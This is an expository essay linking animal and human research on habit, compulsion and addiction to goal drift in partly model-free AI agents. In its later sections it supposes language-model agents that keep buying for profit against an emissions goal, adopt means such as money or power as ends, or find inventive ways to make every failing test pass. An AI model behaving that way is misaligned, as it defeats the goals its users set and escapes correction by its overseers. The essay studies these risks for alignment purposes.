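# Habit, compulsion and goal drift in partly model-free AI agents

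## Goals, habits and agents that plan only part of the time

A person who sets out for the grocery store on a Sunday may drive to the laboratory by mistake. Bouton (2021) uses this example in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review of how habits form and break. The driver still wants groceries and knows where the store is, but the road triggers the turns they make every working day.

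Researchers who study habit ask how behaviour becomes disconnected from its purpose in this way. Much of their work began with rats pressing levers for food. Psychiatrists later drew on it to explain addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people repeat actions they often know are harmful or senseless. A similar question now arises for AI agents, programs that pursue an assigned goal over many steps, because they too can mix planning with responses learned earlier.

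*Goal-directed control* means choosing an action for its expected outcome, based on how much one values that outcome now. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, require that the behaviour reflect knowledge of what the action brings about and that the outcome be desirable at the moment of choice. A *habit* is an action triggered by a familiar situation, whatever its outcome is now worth. Gillan, Robbins and colleagues (2016), in *The role of habit in compulsivity*, give the examples of changing gear and making the whole series of turns along a known route. Habits are mostly convenient, since they leave attention free for other things. On the usual drive to work, a driver who plans and a driver who acts from habit make the same turns, so an onlooker cannot tell which one is planning.

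*Compulsion* is harder to pin down. Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, reported a consensus that it means repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences. Five years later Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2019), in *Defining Compulsive Behavior*, went through 28 psychiatric articles and found nine original definitions. They proposed one of their own, on which a person feels that they have to perform the act while knowing that it does not fit their overall goal. Nobody can ask a rat about either of those things, so animal research has to make do with the observable version, and it is the easier one to apply to machines. It has a known weakness. Many people with OCD or Tourette syndrome can hold their compulsions back for a while when giving in would cost them something, an objection raised in *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?*

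An action is habitual if it persists after its outcome has become worthless, and compulsive if it persists even though it does damage. Either can occur without the other. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does compulsion explain addiction?* that a shift towards habit need not end in compulsion, and they note that rodents will take drugs despite punishment without first having formed a habit.

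### Two ways of learning what to do

Neuroscientists have borrowed their models of the two kinds of control from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how systems learn which actions lead to reward. *Model-based learning* works out an action's value from knowledge of what leads to what. *Model-free learning* stores an action's value from past rewards, without recording which outcome produced them.

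Take an office drinks machine with one button for coffee and one for tea. To a certain office worker a coffee is worth 1 and a tea 0.5. A model-based learner knows which button brings which drink and, at each visit, considers what each drink is worth today. A model-free learner has only a number for each button, and after every cup it adjusts the number for the button it pressed:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

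Q is the stored number, or *cached value*, for pressing that button in that situation, and r is the reward just received, in this case the worth of the cup. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse the cup was than the stored number. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is added to Q. The arrow means that the result on the right becomes the new Q. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses it as a simple model of how people learn to choose between slot machines. In tasks with several steps, the rule also includes the value stored for the next step, so a reward can change the values stored for the earlier actions that led to it.

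With α at 0.2 and a starting value of 0, the first coffee raises Q to 0.2, the second to 0.36, and the tenth to 0.89. If the worker then develops an intolerance that makes coffee worth 0, the model-based learner revises one fact and presses the tea button at the next visit. The model-free learner, if it always takes the higher number, compares 0.89 with the 0.5 it has stored for tea and presses coffee again. It presses coffee three times in all, as Q falls to 0.71, 0.57 and 0.46, before switching to tea. A slower learner, with α at 0.05 and a coffee value that had settled at 1, would press coffee fourteen times before switching.

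Cached values let a model-free agent act quickly, but they also delay its response to change. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as retrospective because a cached value can be updated only through direct experience, whereas a planner can use news about an outcome at once. But the planner has to work through a tree of possible futures, which becomes unrealistic as the tree deepens. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) treats caching as a general answer to this problem, in minds and machines alike, that gains efficiency by giving up flexibility.

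A cruder kind of learning doesn't use reward at all. Wilson and Collins describe a "choice kernel", which follows the same update rule but replaces r with 1 for the option just chosen and 0 for the others. This produces a *value-free habit*, which repetition alone strengthens. In the office example, a model-free learner eventually stops pressing the button because each useless coffee lowers the cached value a little, whereas a value-free habit would get stronger with each press, however bad the coffee.

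### The devaluation test

*Outcome devaluation* tests whether a trained action continues after the outcome it earned has been made worthless. In the standard version, which Bouton describes, a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets separately from lever pressing and follows them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, until it develops an aversion to the food. A comparison group gets the pellets and injections on separate days and forms no such aversion. Finally, both groups get the lever back, but pressing it now produces nothing, a condition psychologists call extinction.

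This design prevents the rat from learning directly that pressing the lever is no longer worthwhile. The illness never follows a lever press, so the cached value of pressing stays where training left it. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat cannot discover the change by tasting them. Pressing will fade in both groups as the food fails to appear, so the test depends on the difference between them. If the rats with the aversion press less, they must have combined two facts that they never experienced together, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. If the two groups press equally, the rats with the aversion are still working for a pellet they would reject, and researchers usually call the behaviour a habit.

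In a related procedure, contingency degradation, the outcome keeps its value but no longer depends on the action. For instance, the pellets arrive whether or not the rat presses. A goal-directed animal then presses less.

The devaluation test is better at detecting goals than habits. A drop in responding confirms goal-directed control, but Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that researchers have no established equivalent test that positively identifies a habit. Instead, they infer habit when responding does not drop. De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, lists other possible reasons for that result: the devaluation may have been too weak, the study may have had too little statistical power, or the behaviour may have served a goal other than the one the experimenter devalued. He gives the example of a well-known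 study in which people who often ate popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, while people who seldom ate it there stopped. This could be habit, but it could also be that regular popcorn eaters feel a film is incomplete without popcorn, even if it is stale. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

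### Addiction and OCD as disorders of habit

People with an addiction keep seeking and using a drug, or gambling, with less and less control and despite mounting harm. Luigjes and colleagues observe that patients can often explain why they started (for pleasure, to relieve stress or because friends did), but that at some stage these reasons stop driving the behaviour and many patients struggle to say what does. The habit theory is an attempt to explain that change. Everitt (2014), in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, defends a version in which drug seeking starts out goal-directed, becomes a habit increasingly triggered by sights and places associated with the drug, and turns compulsive when the prefrontal cortex loses its ability to inhibit the habit. Gillan and colleagues think addiction was probably the first disorder for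 which researchers took habit learning seriously as a model. The theory appeals partly because drugs are rewarding and reward strengthens habits. Heinz and colleagues doubt that the theory fits human patients, because their worst losses often come months or years later, whereas a laboratory rat gets its electric shock immediately. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replied that their argument focuses on the differences between addiction and OCD and omits the similarities.

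OCD involves obsessions, which are intrusive and unwanted thoughts, images or urges, or compulsions, which are acts that a person feels driven to repeat, usually to relieve distress or prevent something feared. *Clinical Correlates of Poor Insight in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* gives estimates of 2.3 to 3.2 percent for the share of people who have it at some point in their lives. A typical compulsion is washing one's hands repeatedly, even when the skin is raw. The older, cognitive explanation is that the person fears contamination, overrates the danger, and washes in order to avert it. In 2000 Ann Graybiel and Scott Rauch proposed that OCD is a disorder of habit learning, because the brain regions implicated in it overlapped with those then thought to underlie habits, which were circuits linking the frontal lobes with the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Gillan and Robbins go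 further and suggest that the fear may be a consequence of the washing, because patients arrive at it as an explanation for something they find themselves doing. The disagreement matters to anyone borrowing from this research, because if the cognitive account is right, compulsive washing is planning from distorted values and has little to do with habit.

When behaviour shifts from goals to habits, the learned responses may have grown unusually strong, or the planning that would normally overrule them may have weakened. Gillan and colleagues stress that a person can fail a devaluation test for either reason.

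### Hybrid agents

A *hybrid agent*, or partly model-free agent, chooses partly by planning and partly from learned responses. People appear to be hybrid agents. In *Disorders of compulsivity*, Voon, Derbyshire and colleagues (2014) gave patients and healthy volunteers a choice game called the two-step task. They described the participants' decisions as based on w times the planned value of an option plus (1 − w) times its cached value. The *model-based weight*, w, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives planning's share in the choice.

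A blend of planned and cached values can lead to the wrong choice even when the planning is faultless. On the day coffee becomes worthless to the office worker, its planned value is 0 but its cached value is 0.89, while both values for tea are 0.5. Coffee's blended value stays above tea's as long as w, the weight on planning, is below about 0.44. An agent with w = 0.4 would therefore press the coffee button even though its planned value for coffee was correctly 0. The choice thus depends heavily on *arbitration*, the process that sets how much weight each kind of control gets.

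Game-playing programs for Go and chess are the clearest machine examples of this mixture. A trained network quickly estimates how good a position is, and a search plays out possible continuations. Carvalho and colleagues explain that such a search starts only from the current position, and that learned values can help to choose which continuations to run. If someone changed the scoring rule after training and updated only the search, it would correctly score continuations that reached the end of the game, but it would still evaluate the rest using estimates learned under the old rule.

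A language-model agent, which is a language model with access to tools such as a code editor or a web browser, is harder to classify. Training has strengthened certain responses to certain kinds of text, but the agent can also write out reasoning before it acts, comparing options and their likely results. For example, training may have rewarded an agent, over thousands of programming tasks, for fixing every failing test it found. If a user then asks it to leave one test failing for now, the written reasoning may take the request into account and change what the agent does, or the trained response may prevail. It is not obvious that this reasoning counts as planning, because it comes from the same trained network as the response it would have to override, whereas the game player's search is a separate procedure.

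### Three things that goal drift can mean

*Goal drift* is an agent's departure over time from the goal it was given. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures goal drift in language-model agents using a simulated investment fund. In one set-up, the agent's goal is to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, but its instructions are to pursue profit first as a step towards that goal. Once the fund reaches a certain size, the agent should return to the original goal by buying low-emission stocks and selling the rest. Arike and colleagues measure drift by what the agent buys and what it fails to sell. They deliberately make no claim about its internal states, which is sensible, but it means that their measure doesn't distinguish between the quite different causes that could lead an agent to keep buying for profit.

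The agent's goal may be intact even though its behaviour no longer serves it. The agent would choose low-emission stocks if it worked the problem out afresh, but after many quarters of buying for profit, the quarterly update now triggers the same purchases. Like the Sunday driver's behaviour, this is *entrenchment*, the persistence of learned behaviour after it has stopped serving the agent's goal.

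Alternatively, the goal itself may have changed, so that the agent now pursues profit for its own sake. Arike and colleagues are concerned with one form of this change, intrinsification, in which a system adopts a means, such as making money or gaining power, as a permanent objective. Such an agent may still adapt. If low-emission stocks became the profitable ones, it would buy them, whereas an entrenched agent might keep placing its old orders. By the standard of the devaluation test, its behaviour would be goal-directed, but towards the wrong goal.

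The remaining possibility is that training never instilled the intended goal. The model may have learned to pursue whatever goal the recent text in its context suggested, which in training nearly always matched its instructions. In that case its goal has not drifted. The mismatch was there from the start, and it appears late only because a long task eventually produces a situation in which the recent text suggests a different goal from the instructions.

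These cases call for different remedies. More planning should help an entrenched agent, since the agent would reject what it is doing if it planned. But more planning could make an agent better at pursuing the wrong thing if its goal has changed or was never right. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse appears to be entrenched, and its behavior offers little direct evidence about how an agent might come to want something else. The remaining question is which of the three cases the research on habit suggests is more likely, and in which agents.

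## Theories of how outdated behaviour keeps control

Researchers have proposed several computational accounts of why an agent can keep repeating an action that no longer serves its purpose. The accounts differ in what they assume the agent has stored and when planning can override it. They also imply different remedies, so the right remedy depends on which account fits the agent.

A small example makes the theories easier to compare. An agent chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B. Under its original goal, A was worth 1.0 and B was worth 0.6, and long training has stored these as its cached values. Then the goal changes, so that A is worth 0 and B is still worth 0.6. The agent's planner uses the new values, but its cached values are still the old ones. As in the coffee example, the agent scores each option as w times its planned value plus (1 − w) times its cached value, and takes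 the option with the higher score. B scores 0.6 whatever w is, because its planned and cached values are the same. A scores 1 − w, so the agent still chooses A whenever w is below 0.4.

At w = 0.3, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.60. The agent chooses A and gets no reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's cached value falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and its score to 0.63, so the agent chooses A again. The cached value then falls to 0.81 and the score to about 0.57, so the agent switches to B after two outdated choices.

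This problem is mild only because the agent's reward changed along with its goal. Suppose a program that manages an investment fund is told to cut emissions, but the signal that updates its cached values still rewards profit. The old choice still earns a reward of 1, as its cached value predicts. There is no prediction error, so the program never drops that choice, even though its learning is working as designed.

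The example takes w as given. In it, training can do little to make the agent more persistent in choosing A, because A's cached value cannot rise above 1.0. Theories of arbitration are attempts to explain what sets w and why long practice might lower it.

### Control by the less uncertain system

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain uses a planner and a store of cached values in parallel. For each action, it uses the value from whichever system's estimate is less uncertain. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, not risk. Someone who is certain that a lever gives a reward half the time faces risk but isn't uncertain about the lever's value.

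In the simulations, an animal had to press a lever and then enter the food magazine, the tray where pellets arrive. Each system had a probability distribution over the possible values of each action, and the variance of that distribution measured the system's uncertainty. The model used the mean from the system with the smaller variance. It then chose an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen.

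Both systems started with equally little knowledge, but the planner learned faster at first. When a pellet arrives, a planner can immediately update the value of every action that leads to it. The caching system learns the value of pressing the lever from the value stored for the next step, so it takes many repetitions for the pellet to affect the values of earlier actions.

The planner is at a disadvantage because it has to compute values afresh each time. Daw and colleagues added noise at every step of its search to represent the shortcuts a real brain would have to take. Practice does not remove this noise, but the caching system avoids it by looking up a stored value. After enough training, the caching system became more certain than the planner about the lever press and took control of it.

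The planner kept control in two cases. One was entering the magazine, which is only one step from the food and so needs less search. The other was when the simulated animal had two actions that earned different foods, because it had less experience of each action and the caching system never became reliable enough to take over. Both exceptions match results from rats, although Daw and colleagues concede that the evidence on magazine entry is less persuasive.

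The model also explains why a habit can persist after its outcome loses value. In a devaluation test, the cached value of pressing stays where training left it. Its uncertainty also stays low, because that depends on the animal's experience of pressing, and the animal has had no more of it. The cached system therefore keeps control even though its value for pressing is outdated.

Daw and colleagues mention that an agent could instead average the two values, weighting each by its certainty. If the weights are inversely proportional to variance, the planner's weight, w, drops below 0.4 once the variance of the planner's value is more than 1.5 times that of the cached value. In the worked example, a briefly trained agent might then abandon A at once, while a copy with the same knowledge and much longer training would keep choosing it.

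Other models let w move from moment to moment. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, fitted one of these to the choices of people with and without OCD. It estimates how unreliable each system has become from that system's recent prediction errors, and updates w at the rate

dw/dt = a(1 − w) − bw

Here a rises as cached values become less reliable, and b rises as planning becomes less reliable. If both hold steady, w settles at a/(a + b). Surprises about where actions lead push the agent towards habit, and surprises about reward push it towards planning. In the earlier example, the fund program's profits arrive as expected, so it gets no surprises about reward and nothing in this model would raise its w.

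### Planning only when it is worth the wait

In the model of Daw and colleagues, the planner runs all the time, even when its answer goes unused. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray objected in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) that the model cannot explain why practised choices are faster. Rats new to a maze pause at its junctions and look from one path to the other, but they do this less after long training. People learning which response a symbol calls for also react faster once they have worked out the rule.

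Keramati and colleagues propose that the agent first decides whether planning is worth the delay. It works out an action's value by planning only if

value of perfect information > average reward rate × time needed to plan

The right-hand side is the reward the agent could have earned by acting during the time spent planning. The left-hand side is how much more reward it would expect if it knew the action's true value. Knowing the true value helps only if it changes the choice, either because the action that looked best turns out to be worse than the second best, or because another action turns out to be better than the one that looked best. The caching system supplies the estimate of this gain. It keeps a range of likely values for each action, and the more the ranges of the leading actions overlap, the more the agent can expect to gain from planning.

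In the worked example, A's cached value is 1.0 and B's is 0.6. Suppose that early in training the likely values of A form a bell curve around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected gain from learning A's true value is then about 0.033. Long training might narrow the standard deviation to 0.1. A's true value would then have to be four standard deviations below its cached value before B became the better choice, and the expected gain from learning it is less than a millionth. If the delay from planning reduces the agent's reward by 0.02, planning is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

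Their simulations showed the same pattern. The simulated animal changed its behaviour immediately when devaluation came after 40 rewarded trials, but carried on as before when it came after 240, because it had stopped planning after about 100.

The agent uses only what the caching system has stored to decide whether to plan. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that this causes problems when new information reaches only the planner, as when a person receives verbal instructions. The cached values and their ranges don't change, so neither does the estimated benefit of planning. When an instruction changes the agent's goal, nothing therefore prompts the agent to plan with the new information.

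In the simulations, the animal eventually began to plan again and broke the habit, because the test delivered no rewards. As the average reward rate fell, the animal gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The cached value of pressing the lever also fell towards that of the alternative, which raised the estimated benefit of planning. An agent that kept earning rewards, whether from the outdated action or from something else, would not get this help in breaking the habit.

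The two theories also lead to conflicting predictions about choices between different outcomes when one is clearly worth more. Keramati and colleagues expect such choices to become habitual after long training, because there is little doubt about which option is better. They read the model of Daw and colleagues as implying that the choices would stay goal-directed. They knew of no experiment that had tested the difference.

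*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a choice game in which the rewards were five times as large on some rounds, and a cue told the players so in advance. The players planned more on those rounds, but only in a version of the game in which planning earned more. A rule that compares uncertainties predicts no change, because higher stakes do not make either planning or cached values more accurate. Kool and colleagues think the result is also hard to explain with the model of Keramati and colleagues, because that model still depends on how uncertain the cached values are.

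They suggest instead that people learn from experience how much reward each kind of control brings in a given task, then subtract a penalty for the effort of planning. On that view, arbitration is partly model-free and could become outdated like any other cached value. An agent that had practised mostly on tasks where planning added nothing might start with a low w on a task that requires planning.

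People also seem to combine planning and cached values within a single evaluation, much as game-playing programs do. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) found in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* that people plan a few steps ahead and use cached values for later steps, and that they plan fewer steps ahead under time pressure.

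An agent can store answers in advance and still respond to a changed goal. Its old behaviour becomes entrenched when the stored answers include the old rewards. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation, which stores how often each situation is likely to follow from the present one and keeps the rewards separate. They present it as a compromise between planning and caching values. If A's outcome became worthless, an agent of this kind would combine its stored predictions with the new rewards and avoid A straight away. It would have more trouble if A began to lead somewhere else.

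### Habits without values

The accounts so far treat a habit as an action with a high cached value, but in 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig used computer simulations to argue that habits are value-free. If habits depend on values, relearning a value should be enough to change a habit, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019).

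Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in a chapter on the same theme, point out that psychologists since William James have described habits in this way, which fits poorly with reinforcement learning. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) makes a similar objection, since model-free learning depends entirely on how rewarding past outcomes were.

Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, use an equation that works like the choice kernel, except that a habit can grow and decay at different rates. Each time a person performs a behaviour in its usual setting, the strength of the habit, H, changes to

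H ← H − dH + g(1 − H)

where d sets how fast the habit decays and g how fast it grows. If the person skips the behaviour, only the decay applies. With steady repetition, H rises quickly at first and then levels off at g/(g + d).

Zhang and colleagues tested this equation on toothbrushing, in studies of 40 and 79 people with motion sensors on their brushes. Habit strength calculated from past brushing predicted future brushing better than people's own ratings of their habits did. In the larger study, it also predicted better than a simple count of how often they had brushed. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the equation with a model that learned from reward, so the result does not show whether habits are value-free.

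The worked example comes out very differently on this account because habit strengths replace the cached values. A's strength is 1, since the agent has chosen it every time, and B's is 0. With w still at 0.3, A scores 0.70 as before, but only the planned value now contributes to B's score, which falls from 0.60 to 0.18. A keeps control as long as w is below 0.625, up from 0.4. Choosing A earns nothing, but the lack of reward doesn't weaken the habit. Each choice of A keeps its strength at 1, so the agent goes on choosing A indefinitely.

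Doing something else would break the habit. Suppose someone makes the agent choose B repeatedly, and each choice moves the strength of B a tenth of the way towards 1 and that of A a tenth of the way towards 0. If left alone after four forced choices, the agent would still go back to A, but after five it would stay with B.

A value-free habit forms only after the agent has repeatedly chosen an action for some other reason, usually a goal or a reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat habits as a by-product of goal-directed learning. This means a value-free habit can preserve an old judgement without any record of the reason for it.

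In *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019), Bernard Balleine and Amir Dezfouli question whether well-practised sequences of actions are value-free habits. They discuss rats that had learned two sequences, each for a different reward. Devaluing an outcome did not reduce the individual responses, which suggested that these were habits, but the rats performed less of the sequence that had earned the devalued outcome. Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that the sequences were goal-directed even though their parts looked habitual. The finding counts less against the claim that simple responses can be value-free.

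An agent can have both cached values and value-free habits. They are hard to tell apart from the agent's behaviour alone, because both make it continue a practised action when a planner would stop.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

A cached value normally stops changing once it predicts the reward correctly. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, modelled what might happen if a drug prevented that. The model draws on research into neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. These neurons fire in response to an unexpected reward and stop responding once the animal has learned to expect it, so their activity behaves much like a prediction error. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the signal arrives whether or not the reward was expected.

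In Redish's model an agent leaves one situation, S, and enters another, S′. The prediction error on taking the drug is

δ = max{γᵈ[R(S′) + V(S′)] − V(S) + D(S′), D(S′)}

V is the cached value of a situation and R is the ordinary reward for entering it. The factor γᵈ, with γ between 0 and 1, reduces the value of anything that comes after a delay of d. D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes. The agent then updates the value of the situation it left:

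V(S) ← V(S) + αδ

The expression takes the larger of two quantities. The second, D on its own, produces the addiction because it keeps the error from ever falling below D, so every dose raises the cached value a little more. If the drug only added D to the usual error, the cached value would stop rising once it equalled the ordinary reward plus D.

In one of Redish's simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1.0 and a surge of only 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no delay, the cached value first rises to about 1, as it would for any reward of that size. After that, each dose adds 0.0025, so 400 more doses add another 1.0. In this model, a person starts using a drug because it is rewarding and later prefers it to things that are more rewarding.

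The same feature of the equation makes the agent ignore harm. If a punishment arrives with the drug, R falls, perhaps far below zero, but the error is still at least D, so the cached value still rises. This is closer to compulsion than anything in the arbitration theories, because in those theories a harmful result would lower the cached value of the action that led to it.

The simulated addict takes drugs less often when they cost more, although its use falls only about half as steeply as it does for ordinary rewards. It will also choose another reward over the drug if that reward is large enough. Redish suggests that this may explain why some patients use less cocaine when a treatment programme gives them vouchers for abstaining, and predicts that vouchers will work best early on, before the value of the drug has grown too large.

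Some evidence from the brain fits the model. In rats that have learned to associate a signal with cocaine, dopamine rises both at the signal and at the drug, whereas a fully expected ordinary reward should produce a rise only at the signal. That experiment was published before Redish proposed the model, so its result does not count as a successful prediction.

Redish did not believe that values grow without limit, because the body adapts to a drug. In a second version of the model, each dose made both the ordinary reward and the surge about one percent less effective. The values then stayed finite, and the behaviour was similar. A recent critique, *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, raises the more basic objection that models built on prediction errors may fit poorly with how people experience addiction.

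A faulty reward signal would have the effect that Redish describes only if the fault affected the prediction error itself. If a scoring program simply gave an AI agent a fixed amount of extra reward each time it took a wrong action, an ordinary learning rule would settle on the inflated value. The agent would still prefer the wrong action, but that preference would stop growing, and it would disappear if someone repaired the scoring and training continued.

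### When the goal is the habit

So far, the outdated behaviour has been an action that continues after its goal is gone. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposed that people can also choose their goals by habit.

Kool and colleagues explain that a planner needs a goal, and that at any moment a person could pursue an enormous number of them, most of them absurd. Working out the consequences of each would take far too long. It is quicker to store a value for each goal in each kind of situation, based on how rewarding it has been before, and to plan only for the goal with the highest value. A journalist, for instance, might set out to get interviews every day because doing so has always been useful. Getting each interview still takes fresh planning, since reaching a president requires different steps from reaching a dissident.

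Cushman and Morris tested the idea with a game in which each option usually led to one of two places, blue or red. Two different options might both usually lead to blue, so choosing either showed that the player was aiming for blue. Occasionally the game sent the player to a green place instead, with the same probability whatever the player had chosen. A reward at green therefore gives a planner no reason to change its next choice between blue and red. Yet such a reward influenced how often players later chose a different option that usually led to the place they had been aiming for. They had not chosen that option on the rewarded round, so they must have credited the reward to the goal.

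In this version of the worked example, A and B would be goals instead of actions. For the fund program, A might be making a profit and B cutting emissions. With w at 0.3, the program would choose profit out of habit and then plan competently to achieve it. Its purchases would pass a devaluation test, because only its choice of goal would be outdated.

This account comes closest to describing an agent whose goal has been replaced. By the same logic, a coding agent that had succeeded thousands of times by making every test pass might adopt that aim whenever it saw a failing test, and find inventive ways to achieve it. But the theory is about how a person chooses among goals they already have, and the choice depends on cached values. If pursuing profit stopped being rewarded, the cached value of that goal would fall and the program would turn to emissions. An agent that had come to want profit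 for its own sake would be harder to correct.

Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, tested 86 volunteers for habits left by past rewards. The volunteers judged moving, coloured shapes by colour, shape or direction of motion, with a symbol showing which rule to use. Correct answers under one rule had an 85 percent chance of earning money, compared with 15 percent under the other two. After a break, the volunteers continued without any rewards. They were still more accurate and slightly faster under the rule that had paid most often, but Ballard and colleagues found no reliable sign that the volunteers had become worse at switching to the other rules.

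This advantage lasts but lacks the rigidity of a habit. The experiment may also have been poorly suited to detecting rigidity, because the volunteers were told which goal to pursue on every trial rather than choosing one themselves.

Habit might also influence planning by limiting what a person considers. Kool and colleagues suggest that cached values help decide which options get a proper evaluation. Zhang and colleagues describe a related theory in which habitual options come to mind first, and people often act on them without looking further if they seem good enough. In the worked example, an agent that never thought of B would choose A even with the weight on planning (w) at 1, because it would have no alternative to evaluate. In *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) applies model-free learning to mental operations more generally, which would mean that ways of thinking can also become habitual.

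These theories all start with behaviour that once served its purpose and explain what happens after the purpose changes, so they don't cover an agent that never acquired the intended goal.

### Four predictions

Daw et al. and Keramati et al. both predict that outdated behaviour will persist more after longer training, because practice shifts control away from planning. Value-free habits also strengthen with repetition until they level off, and in Redish's model a drug becomes more attractive with every dose.

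Cached values with a fixed w produce only a weak version of the effect. If the agent in the worked example learns A's value from zero, it needs 19 rewards before it makes one outdated choice and 29 before it makes two. It would never make three, however long it trained. The same limit applies to the cached value of a goal. If persistence keeps growing long after the rewards have become predictable, something else must be changing, such as the balance between planning and habit.

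Outdated behaviour should also persist more when planning is uncertain, slow or effortful, though different theories predict different parts of this. Daw and colleagues attribute it to the planner's uncertainty, which a demanding task can increase by making the search less accurate. Keramati and colleagues focus on the time planning takes, so they expect an agent to rely more on habit when planning is slow or rewards are plentiful. Their rule does not account for how much the planner knows, so an agent might stop to plan even when its plans were poor. Kool and colleagues expect people to plan more when the added reward justifies the effort, and they extend this to the choice of goals. The claim that habits are value-free does not, on its own, imply anything about the time or effort of planning, and neither does Redish's model.

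Feedback should correct cached values, including those attached to goals, but it should not change value-free habits, no matter how many disappointing results follow. Redish's simulated addict should not learn from such results either, as long as it keeps receiving the drug.

A test of this prediction must use feedback that reflects the new goal. An agent that still receives the old reward will persist simply because its old behaviour is still rewarded. The test must also run long enough for a slow learner to change its behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the agent in the worked example would choose A sixteen times before giving it up, and for most of that time it would appear to have a value-free habit.

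Finally, an agent may know the right outcome and still act wrongly. Zhang and colleagues describe how Mark Rutte, then prime minister of the Netherlands, told people at a press conference not to shake hands because of Covid-19, then immediately shook hands with a medical expert. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who walks up to a door he knows is closed for renovation and changes course only when he realises his mistake.

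The arbitration theories and the value-free account all allow an agent to follow an outdated habit despite knowing the right action, but they differ about what happens to that knowledge. According to Daw and colleagues, the planner keeps working while the habit controls behaviour, so brain recordings should show its preference for the right action at the moment of the mistake. According to Keramati and colleagues, an agent acting from habit has not made a plan, but it could answer correctly if something made it stop and think. Redish's model contains no planner, so the agent has no such knowledge to ignore.

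Asking an agent what its action will bring about therefore only partly reveals why it acted. A wrong answer suggests that its planning is at fault. If the agent acted out of habit, we would expect it to answer correctly, but it could also do so if its goal had changed and it acted because it wanted that outcome.

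## Animal experiments on habits and punished drug seeking

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1981 that rats press a lever to get the food it produces. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received a second kind whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then used lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to put each rat off one of the two foods. In a later test in which the lever produced no food, rats that had been put off the earned food pressed less than rats that had been put off the free food. Both groups had felt ill and lost their taste for one food, so neither illness nor a poor appetite explains the difference, and the rats must have known which food the lever produced.

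Even the rats that had come to dislike the food they earned kept pressing the lever a little. Dickinson later wrote that he and Adams had suspected this remaining pressing was habitual. In 1982 Adams found that after much longer training, devaluing the food no longer reduced pressing, and this became the standard laboratory evidence that practice turns actions into habits.

A team at Cardiff University later produced both results in the same animals. Each rat worked in two boxes, one with a lever that delivered food pellets and the other with a lever that delivered sugar solution. It earned about 500 rewards in one box and 50 in the other. By the end of training, the rats pressed the lever with more training 14.9 times a minute and the other 8.1 times. The experimenters then let each rat have as much as it wanted of one reward for an hour, and tested it for 15 minutes on each lever without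 giving any rewards.

Healthy rats pressed the less practised lever less when they had filled up on the reward it used to bring. They pressed the practised lever just as much whichever reward they had filled up on, even though they no longer wanted the one they were full of. In both boxes, they checked the food tray less often when they were full of that box's reward, and they turned the food down when the experimenters offered it after the test.

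### Why some training produces habits sooner

Rats also tend to become insensitive to devaluation more readily when trained on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, for example one pellet for every 20 on average. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a delay, say 60 seconds on average, and the next press collects it. Suppose a rat that presses at random moments doubles its rate from 10 to 20 presses a minute. On the ratio schedule, it gets 60 pellets an hour instead of 30. On the interval schedule, it gets about 57 instead of 55, because most of the time there is no pellet to collect.

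Dickinson argues that a rat stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Interval schedules weaken that connection, and so does long practice, because a well-trained rat presses at a steady rate and seldom finds out what happens when it stops. On this account, repetition causes habits only indirectly, whereas the theory of value-free habits treats it as the whole cause.

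Having a choice of actions seems to protect against habit. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, got the opposite result to Adams. Dickinson and colleagues suggested that this was because rats in such experiments learn several actions for several rewards, and so keep noticing what each action brings. The Cardiff rats also learned two actions for two rewards, but they never had both levers available at once, and they did form a habit.

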